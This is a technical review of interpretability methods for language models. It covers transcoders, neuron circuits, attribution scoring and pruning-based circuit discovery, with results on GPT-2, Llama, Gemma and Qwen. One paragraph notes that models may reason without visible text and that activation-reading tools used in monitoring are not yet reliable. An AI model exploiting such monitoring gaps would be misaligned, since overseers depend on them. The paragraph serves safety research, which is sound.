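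Other researchers questioned what the toy example shows. One argued that unfaithfulness matters mainly when it leads to wrong predictions, and asked for inputs on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Such inputs exist outside the training data. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, while four lookup features of the form above would give i = 0. Lange and colleagues liked the idea of the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. Two models could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the school method, and an explanation that confused the two would still be wrong.

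Another critic pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, and that the licence example might be just one missed feature. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to explain how the model solved the task, and that their concern is that training encourages it to miss features in middle layers. The toy network proves that this can happen, but one case study is little evidence of how often it does.

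They proposed adding up the lengths of a feature's directions separately, so that writing to N layers would count N times instead of √N times. Someone who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers, probably because tanh levels off anyway. In the example above, the penalty for writing to two layers would rise only from 0.89 to 0.96, still far below 1.52. Limiting each feature to the next few layers would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would also split features that really persist.

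### Open tools and changing priorities

Ameisen and colleagues released the code for their graph viewer, and Hanna and colleagues published cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Others have since used these transcoders to study how few features a graph needs. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) prunes the features before using a language model to describe them. It scores each feature by attribution, comparing the prompt with an altered version, and then raises the scores of borderline features that have more effect together with the selected ones than alone.

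One of Chen and colleagues' tasks was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Keeping 50 feature activations per prompt gave an average sufficiency of 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Gemma. Keeping 200 gave 0.43 and 0.55. Without the extra credit, the scores for 50 were 0.27 and 0.29, a small difference compared with the variation between prompts. They chose these limits because people struggle to understand circuits with 400 or more features. Even with 200 activations, circuits small enough for a person to read left about half of the behaviour unexplained.

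Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal that attribution graphs served. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to investigate actual misbehaviour by deployed models.

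The newer tools mostly describe what a model represents rather than each step of its computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that trains Claude to translate activations into text, because the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are still complex. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve a method that uses averaged Jacobians to read concepts from a model's middle layers. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is making progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

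## Using the network's own neurons instead of learned features

An MLP already has much the same form as a transcoder, with neurons in place of features. Researchers trained substitutes because they considered neurons too polysemantic to explain, but they seldom checked how much better the substitutes were. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison by running a standard set of autoencoder tests on MLP neurons.

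On a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, probing accuracy was 0.876 with neurons and 0.879 with autoencoder features. The neurons also showed almost no absorption. But a network with random weights reached 0.837 on probing and also showed almost no absorption, so these tests are weak evidence that either neurons or autoencoder features are the right units. Circuits allow a more direct comparison of the two.

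### MLP activations and MLP outputs

Marks and colleagues tested verb agreement in Pythia-70M and found that neuron circuits were far larger than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues point out that the "neurons" in such comparisons were entries of the MLP output, not the MLP activations. Each output entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer and, like an entry of the residual stream, has no nonlinearity of its own.

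Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences per construction to find circuits and 40 more to score them. With integrated gradients, the attribution method that Marks and colleagues used, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. The factor was similar in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did, but a better attribution method eliminated this difference.

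### RelP

Integrated gradients need a backward pass for every point they average over, while relevance patching (RelP) needs only one in total. RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the model but leaves the forward calculation unchanged.

Several nonlinear operations in a transformer multiply a value by a factor that also depends on the input. RelP treats that factor as a constant:

- Normalisation divides the stream vector by a measure of its size. RelP holds the size fixed.
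- Attention copies information from earlier tokens in certain proportions. RelP holds the proportions fixed.
- The nonlinear function in Llama's MLPs, called SiLU, computes x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. RelP holds σ(x) fixed.

One more rule is necessary because Llama, like most recent models, has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. If x is the MLP's input, a neuron computes

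g = w_gate · x, u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u = σ(g) × g × u

With σ(g) fixed, the gradient of a multiplied by the input x is

σ(g) × (u × g + g × u) = 2a

This credits the input with twice the neuron's actual activation. For example, if g = 2 and u = 3, then σ(g) is 0.88 and a is 5.28, but the input is credited with 10.56. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this multiplication (the half rule), so that the scores of a layer's inputs add up to the layer's output. Otherwise, a path through three gated MLPs would count eight times too much compared with one that bypassed them.

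In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution estimates with real ablations on sentences in which one person gives something to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 with ordinary attribution to 0.956 with RelP, with smaller gains for attention outputs. When they repeated the agreement test on Pythia-70M in Marks and colleagues' setup, they still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, so a better attribution rule apparently helps much less when the units are the wrong ones.

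Arora and colleagues applied RelP to the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B and found circuits with nearly perfect sufficiency and necessity that used about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token. These circuits are about as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. If anything, the comparison favoured the autoencoders, because their circuits could include error nodes, each of which contains a whole vector.

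Some of the neurons have clear roles. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. Another in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English, while its positive values seem to mark Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". A neuron in a gated MLP can have two meanings, one for each sign.

The connections are far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to get a sufficiency above 80%. A list of 200 neurons is short enough to read, but it doesn't show how the neurons work together.

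### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tried a task that Anthropic researchers had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first identify Texas and then recall Austin, or it might have memorised the answer as a single fact. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold for this question. Arora and colleagues used automatically written descriptions to pick out 23 of these neurons and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups the Anthropic team had found in a different model.

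To test the groups, they multiplied each one's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. They then tested one "say a capital" neuron from layer 23 on 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, changing that neuron's activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

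This is good evidence that the model has a separate step from state to capital, and the method found it without training a dictionary. The evidence that the 23 neurons are the whole mechanism is much weaker, because the researchers selected them by hand from a set eleven times as large and chose a factor for each group. Some neurons also fit their group loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

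### Neuron features

If neurons work this well, transcoders may succeed partly by copying them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so the researchers first had to define which input direction it responds to. When a neuron is strongly active, its gate value g is usually positive, while its up-projection value u can have either sign. If g and u are of similar size, the neuron responds most to the direction w_up + w_gate when u is positive and to w_up − w_gate when u is negative. The researchers therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of u.

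A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder is closely aligned with a neuron's input direction and whose decoder is closely aligned with the same neuron's output direction. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. In most of the transcoders these features form a distinct cluster, so the threshold is not arbitrary. A neuron feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the text that activates the neuron.

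Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons. This holds when counting the features in a dictionary, but the features that do have a counterpart (neuron features) are active more than ten times as often as the others. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features make up 6% of the dictionary but 58% of all feature activations. In the 27B model, the figures are 37% and 83%. The share of activations depends on the layers and the threshold. Averaged over the second half of each model, with a threshold of 0.7, it ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

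For all but one of the transcoders tested, neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of attribution graphs. This is consistent with *Sparse Transformer*, in which a transcoder came close to recovering a layer's known units, since those units were also neurons.

### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

A transcoder could copy neurons and also find real structure that no single neuron represents. Researchers can check for this by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. Each active feature adds the outer product of its decoder and encoder directions to the transcoder's Jacobian, so researchers can score any group of features separately.

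In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was about the same with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together. Across the later layers, keeping only as many of the most active neurons as the transcoder had active features matched or beat the full transcoder.

The measure doesn't automatically favour single neurons. Suppose two neurons with perpendicular directions are active and respond equally strongly. A feature that reads and writes equal parts of both has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the Jacobian, the same as either neuron alone. The low score therefore suggests that most of the other features don't match even simple combinations of neurons.

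Shabalin and Piotrowski also briefly examined two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This would be expected if such features skip steps that the model takes, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Transcoders trained from different seeds

Like autoencoders, transcoders learn different features when training starts from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that both transcoders in a pair had learned, applying the standard Paulo and Belrose had used for autoencoders.

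| Features in the dictionary | Found with both seeds | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Most of the recurring features are neuron features in all but the largest dictionary. Making the dictionary 30 times larger only about doubled the number of recurring features, to roughly the number of units in the layer (10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting each sign separately).

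Part of the reason is that many of the other features learn little. Their encoders had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with close to zero for neuron features. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was little worse. Training evidently leaves many encoder directions undetermined, so a feature that starts at a neuron and stays there isn't evidence that the neuron is the right unit.

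JumpReLU transcoders are an exception to the claim that only neuron features are stable. Those with about 262,000 features had some 67,000 that recurred across seeds but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features were not neuron features. Most of their active features also moved well away from their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these features are. Many of the openly available transcoders use JumpReLU, including those for Gemma 3, so the claim holds for one training method and not for transcoders in general.

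### Preserving predictions and reconstructing outputs

A replacement model can also use neurons, by keeping only the most active ones in each layer. Ameisen and colleagues had found that such models did worse than transcoders both at reconstructing MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw the same in Gemma 3 4B, where the reconstructions were worse than a constant would have been. They then added a trained linear correction to the output y of the remaining neurons:

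ŷ = W y + b

The correction keeps the neurons as separate units because it changes only their output directions. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by the KL divergence between the original and resulting next-token probabilities. However, the neurons' reconstruction error was still much higher. The results were similar across the models tested.

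The two measures can disagree because reconstruction error counts every direction equally, while later layers may use only some of them. For example, if an MLP outputs (3, 4) and only the first entry affects the prediction, a substitute that outputs (3, 0) leaves the prediction unchanged despite a squared error of 16, or 64% of the output's squared length. A substitute that outputs (1, 4) changes the prediction, although its squared error is only 4, or 16%. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

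The comparison was not quite equal, however, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such correction. The experiment shows that a few dozen neurons per layer contain most of the information needed for the model's predictions, but not that a transcoder with the same extra training would do worse. In attribution graphs, the Gemma 3 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, so more of the influence on the output could be traced through them.

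### What transcoders find that neurons don't

On the 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder features in every model tested. In Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for the transcoder. Most of the tasks on which transcoders did better involved detecting particular two-word phrases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 phrases such as "social security", using the first six layers. For each phrase, they found the single unit that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated that unit most contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons. Many of the neurons still had high AUCs, so a probe can succeed with a unit that mainly represents something else. The neurons' better results on the 113 tasks are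 therefore weaker evidence in their favor.

The transcoders' advantage over neurons depends heavily on how they were trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder's features matched 21.7% of the phrases, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder's features and 0.6% for neurons.

Transcoder features also have a consistent meaning over a wider range of activations than neurons do. In one test, a language model received ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit an eleventh passage belonged to. When all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, the model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons. Neurons are therefore least polysemantic when they are most active, and pruning keeps these activations.

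A case study suggests how transcoders can separate a neuron's meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons were active in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had two features that responded only to "red", and their decoders were close to weighted sums of these and a few other neurons. For one feature, a sum of four neurons had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. Google's Gemma 3 transcoder had only neuron features at the same point in the circuit, and one of them mixed "red" with "transparent", as its neuron did.

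### Early layers, experts and larger changes

The case for using neurons is weakest in early layers. In the first third of the attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes, and usually fewer after stricter pruning. The phrase experiments also used early layers, where a model may need to represent far more word combinations than it has neurons.

The comparison could come out differently for mixture-of-experts models, whose MLP layers consist of many small MLPs, called experts. Only a few experts process each token. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder. A transcoder trained on one such layer had features that closely matched only a quarter of the neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders of the usual size on these models. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in the experts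 matched 20.1% of the two-word phrases, far more than in the ordinary models. But the researchers also saw signs that concepts are spread over several neurons within an expert. They didn't investigate this further.

Most of the evidence on faithfulness also concerns small changes, since a Jacobian doesn't describe what happens after an ablation. The main exception is a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating 87 transcoder features that write to the directions used for the sum reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Of these, 63 had decoders closely aligned with neurons already known to perform addition, and ablating them alone reduced accuracy to 75.2%. Ablating only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But ablating the 24 along with the 63 reduced accuracy further, from 75.2% to 30.6%, so they apparently do carry part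 of the computation.

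## Finding circuits by pruning units and connections

A researcher can also look for a circuit among a network's existing parts by removing those that a chosen task doesn't need. Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster, so they delete weights permanently and want the remaining network to do everything the original did. A circuit only has to reproduce one behaviour, and researchers replace the outputs of the removed parts with ablated values, which often come from running the model on a second prompt. This kind of pruning therefore saves no computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) notes that its techniques generally slow the model down.

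### Connections between heads and MLPs

Researchers usually start from a graph whose nodes are the model's attention heads and MLPs. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier nodes to form each node's input. Each pair of an earlier and a later node is therefore a separate connection, which a researcher can ablate without removing the others. Conmy and colleagues also give each head separate query, key and value inputs. The queries and keys together determine where the head attends, and the head copies the values. Defined this way, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections and 2^32,000 possible circuits.

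To choose which units or connections to keep, researchers need prompts for the task, contrasting prompts and a measure of the output. For example, GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The contrasting prompt replaces "17" with "01", so it doesn't favour any particular ending. The measure can be the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, or the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model and the circuit.

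### Greedy search

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests connections one at a time:

1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go to the node nearest the output. Take one of its incoming connections, replace the value it carries with the value from the contrasting prompt, and run the model.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
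4. Repeat for the node's other connections, then move back to the next node, until the search reaches the input.

On the task about years, ACDC kept 68 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But its performance varied a lot with the task, the measure and the type of ablation. The order of the tests can matter too, because ACDC tests each connection with the earlier removals in place. On one task, ACDC had to visit the heads in a particular order to get good results.

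ACDC is also slow, since it runs the model on the whole set of prompts once for every connection it tests.

### Attribution scoring

Attribution patching replaces these thousands of tests with an estimate from gradients. For the connection from node i to node j, the score is

score(i → j) = (a'_i − a_i) · ∂m/∂x_j

Here a_i is the output of node i on the original prompt, a'_i is its output on the contrasting prompt, x_j is the input to node j, and m is the measure of the model's output. Scoring every connection takes only a few passes through the model, and the researcher keeps the connections with the highest scores.

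Like other attribution estimates, the score is a linear approximation, and integrated gradients or RelP can make it more accurate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of integrated gradients for connections, one that varies the model's input embeddings and one that varies its activations.

None of these scores accounts for the other connections the researcher will remove. Two connections may each look unimportant when the other is present, even if the model needs at least one of them.

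### Learned masks

A mask can take such interactions into account because training adjusts all the choices together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every connection a number z_ij between 0 and 1. Node j then receives

Σ_i [z_ij a_i + (1 − z_ij) a'_i]

A mask value of 1 keeps the connection, and 0 ablates it. If node i writes 2 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the contrasting one, a value of 0.8 passes on 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training changes only the masks to minimise

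task loss + λ × (number of connections kept)

Edge Pruning uses the KL divergence from the full model as its task loss, and adjusts the weight of the size penalty during training to push the circuit towards a chosen sparsity. Gao and colleagues instead use the model's error on the task as the loss, and measure the circuit's size by counting nodes.

Every mask has to end as 0 or 1, so its ordinary gradient is zero, as it is for the thresholds of JumpReLU autoencoders. Hard-concrete sampling avoids this by making the choice random during training. Each mask has a learned parameter θ. At every step, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

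s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

where σ is the logistic function and β is about 2/3. The second line stretches s slightly past 0 and 1 and cuts off the excess, so z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With θ = 0, each happens on 17% of draws. With θ = 3, z is exactly 1 on 80% of draws and exactly 0 on 1%. Between these extremes z varies smoothly with θ, so gradients can pass through. The probability that z is above 0 is σ(θ + 1.6), which is smooth as well, and the sum of these probabilities stands in for the number of connections in the loss. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, use this form, and Edge Pruning uses a slight variant.

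A straight-through estimate keeps the on-off choice when computing the output and uses a smooth substitute only for the gradient. Gao and colleagues give each node a parameter between −1 and 1 and keep the node if the parameter is positive. The slope of this step function is zero almost everywhere, so in the backward pass they replace it with the slope of a sigmoid. This gradient is biased, but the forward pass always runs a circuit in which each node is either fully kept or removed.

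After training, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just meets a target loss. Pruned circuits are often badly calibrated, so the researchers also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits, though they aren't sure this correction is principled. Their masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution ranking at every target loss. However, the search took a lot of compute, because tuning the settings required 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

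### Time, memory and model size

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on GPT-2 small. They used the Mary and John task, called indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Every circuit kept about 3.4% of the connections, and each run used one Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
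|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

According to the researchers, choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than guessing. The methods performed more similarly on easier tasks. The comparison also uses plain attribution, but the integrated-gradients forms generally find better-performing circuits. Some researchers now combine the approaches. In the competition that Arad and colleagues report, one team initialized Edge Pruning's masks with attribution scores so that training converged faster.

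Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory because each node receives its own mixture of original and ablated values, so the model has to store every earlier node's output separately instead of keeping a single running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues still applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections, using 32 H100s for about 35 hours per run. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With an instruction in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 connections reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the whole model. With three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 connections reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 connections, which alone reached 72.5% with the instruction and 68.25% with the examples. The model therefore seems to use much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

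Masking nodes takes less compute than masking connections because a model has far fewer nodes. Haider and colleagues train masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons in one run. On GPT-2 this took about six minutes and 6 GB of memory, and they could run the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. For the name task, the Llama circuit kept about 92 of the model's 1,024 heads and 23 of its 32 MLPs. On a simpler task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, about a fifth of the MLP neurons remained, which is still tens of thousands. The masks also don't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information.

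### Interpreting what remains

A pruned circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers still have to work out what each part does. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region of the CodeLlama circuit. One head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it. A head in layer 10 then attends from the next operand back to the operator and uses the earlier head's result. Together they might compute the value of a simple expression. The researchers call this a hypothesis and don't explain the rest of the circuit's thousand or more connections.

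The parts that pruning keeps are also as polysemantic as they were before. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one attention head performs two functions at different token positions. Researchers who studied the positions separately could tell the two functions apart. Conmy and colleagues treated the head as the same unit at every position, so the functions couldn't be distinguished in ACDC's output.

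Using smaller units helps only up to a point, because there are more of them to test and interpret. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form more than 600 million pairs across different layers, too many for ACDC to test one by one. Masks can act on individual weights, but these are even more numerous. Gao and colleagues try to avoid this problem by pruning models they trained to have few connections. Even in these models, they had to remove some useless nodes by hand and found that concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

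### How the prompts shape the circuit

A search that uses contrasting prompts can find only the components that behave differently on the two prompts. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on small transformers compiled from known programs, including one that reverses a list. The original and contrasting lists contained different numbers, but the position information was the same. A component that depended only on position had the same value on both lists, so replacing one value with the other changed nothing. The researchers could recover such components only after randomising the position information in the contrasting input. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered the whole circuit.

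The choice of measure also affects which heads ACDC finds. In the name task, some of GPT-2's heads reduce the score of the correct name, and an explanation of the model's behaviour should include them. When ACDC was set to maximise the logit difference between the right and wrong names, it left these heads out because removing them increases that difference. When it used the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

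*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure also assumes a task has only one mechanism. The procedure averages scores over all prompts and returns one circuit. Suppose a connection raises the correct answer's score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so it looks irrelevant, although the model may use it differently in two kinds of sentence. Such sign changes do occur. Arad and colleagues describe an entry that measured how consistent each connection's sign was across samples and discarded the inconsistent connections. This made circuits more reliable on average, but it could also hide a second mechanism.

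### Two parts that do the same job

Pruning can leave out a part that the model uses if another part does the same job. Suppose two units, x and y, are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 when ablated, and a later unit computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The result is 1 if either x or y is 1, so this is a logical OR. The three search methods handle it differently:

- ACDC sets x to 0 first. The result is still 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so it removes x. When it then sets y to 0, the result falls to 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so it keeps y. If it had started with y, it would have kept x.
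- Attribution patching takes the gradient where both units are 1. The ReLU's input there is −1, so its slope is 0, and both units get a score of 0.
- A learned mask can keep one unit for a size penalty of λ or both for 2λ. The task loss is the same, so it keeps one, and the random starting values can decide which.

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with such an OR and found this pattern, except that the mask method also kept some unnecessary nodes. Integrated gradients can do better here. If x and y rise from 0 to 1 together, the output's slope with respect to each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each unit gets a score of 0.5.

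A circuit that contains only y has a sufficiency of 1. Its necessity is 0, because x keeps the result at 1 when y is ablated. The necessity score therefore shows that the circuit is missing a unit, but not which one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose searching in both directions. Besides ablating parts of a normal run, they start with everything ablated and restore one part at a time. The two tests give different results depending on how the later unit combines its inputs:

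| How the inputs combine | Result with both | After removing one | After restoring one to a fully ablated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: x + y | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating both inputs gives a result of 0 in every row. Removing an input can therefore reveal the inputs of an AND or a sum, while restoring one can reveal the inputs of an OR or a sum. A search that combines removal and restoration finds the inputs of all three.

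On GPT-2 small, ablating circuits from the combined search did more damage than ablating ordinary circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For Edge Pruning circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, the average difference between two runs was about 90 connections smaller. On their own, however, the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the task. In a comparison with an earlier analysis by hand, the inputs to an OR almost always had the same function, while the inputs to an AND usually had different ones.

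Real models can also contain parts that become important only after other parts are removed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 that do little on the name task until someone ablates the heads that normally copy the name, at which point the backups start copying it. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an important head or layer can cause another component to compensate, which they called the hydra effect. A search by ablation could therefore remove the head that the model normally uses, because removing it changes little, and keep the backup instead. Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite problem. Removing some connections made no difference in the full model but did in the circuit, perhaps because the circuit had already lost its backups. They advise researchers to check any finding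 on the full model.

### Different circuits for the same task

If a model has many redundant parts, a task may have many small circuits that all score well. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds per task. The circuits were about equally good, but two of them typically shared only 50–70% of their combined connections. Haider and colleagues report that their method chose mostly the same heads with five different seeds.

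After finding one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for a different one by training another mask with an extra penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They then found 20 good circuits, with less and less in common, and one with just three connections. Other search methods showed the same effect. In their view, a pruned circuit is one of many possible mechanisms for a task, and this redundancy is present in normal operation, rather than appearing as a backup after damage.

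The results show that a small circuit with perfect accuracy need not be unique. They are weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs two independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from the model left 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. An independent second mechanism should have kept working. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. Training also rewarded masks whose removal destroyed performance on the task, so it may have favoured circuits that cause such a drop when removed.

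Training a mask adjusts thousands of values, so it may construct a new way to do the task instead of finding the model's own. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights of a small model so that it could no longer continue repeated text. They used each method to search the shuffled model for a circuit that reproduced the original's outputs. All the methods did worse than on the intact model. But with zero ablation, a mask method and an attribution-based ranking of components still made some progress, although there was no real mechanism to find. Haider and colleagues prefer contrasting prompts for this reason. With these prompts, the removed parts push the model towards a different answer, so the circuit has to contain parts that distinguish the two prompts.

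## Masking individual weights

A weight mask multiplies each weight in a trained network by 0 or 1. The weights stay frozen while training adjusts the mask to find the smallest set of weights that still performs one chosen function. The resulting subnetwork can include only part of a neuron or attention head, because the mask can keep one of a neuron's connections and delete the others.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) masked individual weights in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* because two functions can share a neuron but use different weights. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(w₁a + w₂c), and one task uses only a while another uses only c. A mask over neurons has to keep this neuron for both tasks, but a mask over weights keeps w₁ for the first task and w₂ for the second, showing that the tasks use different connections.

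They train each mask on examples of one function, such as the additions from a network that both adds and multiplies. Each weight w_i becomes b_i w_i, where b_i is 0 or 1, and training minimises

task loss + α Σ_i l_i

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, l_i is a learned number, and σ(l_i) is the probability that b_i is 1. This probability starts at 0.9, and the penalty lowers it unless the function depends on the weight. The gradients come from a straight-through estimate, as they do for some unit masks. The researchers don't allow final mask values between 0 and 1, because these would rescale the weights and could change what the network computes.

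The subnetworks are hard to interpret. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) masked the weights of GPT-2 small for the Mary and John task and found that 1.87% of the weights were enough for 98.4% accuracy. That is still about 1.6 million weights, spread across 93.6% of the model's components. Single weights often have no simple meaning either. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. In transformers trained to have few connections, between 12% and 31% of the weights had one short description that passed this test, and the share was lower in ordinary transformers. Researchers have therefore used weight masks more to find out whether a function has its own weights than to explain how it works.

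### Learning addition twice

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks separate different functions and reuse the same weights for identical ones. Their first network added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between, so the network had partly separated the operations. A feedforward network masked for addition tended to add the numbers even when given a multiplication problem.

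The second network received four numbers and computed a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The masks for the two sums had few weights in common, although the network could have used the same hidden weights for both.

| Weights kept in the feedforward network | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
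| All the others | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would score 1%, so the network had largely learned addition twice. In a recurrent network the separation was almost complete, with 2% and 100% in the last row.

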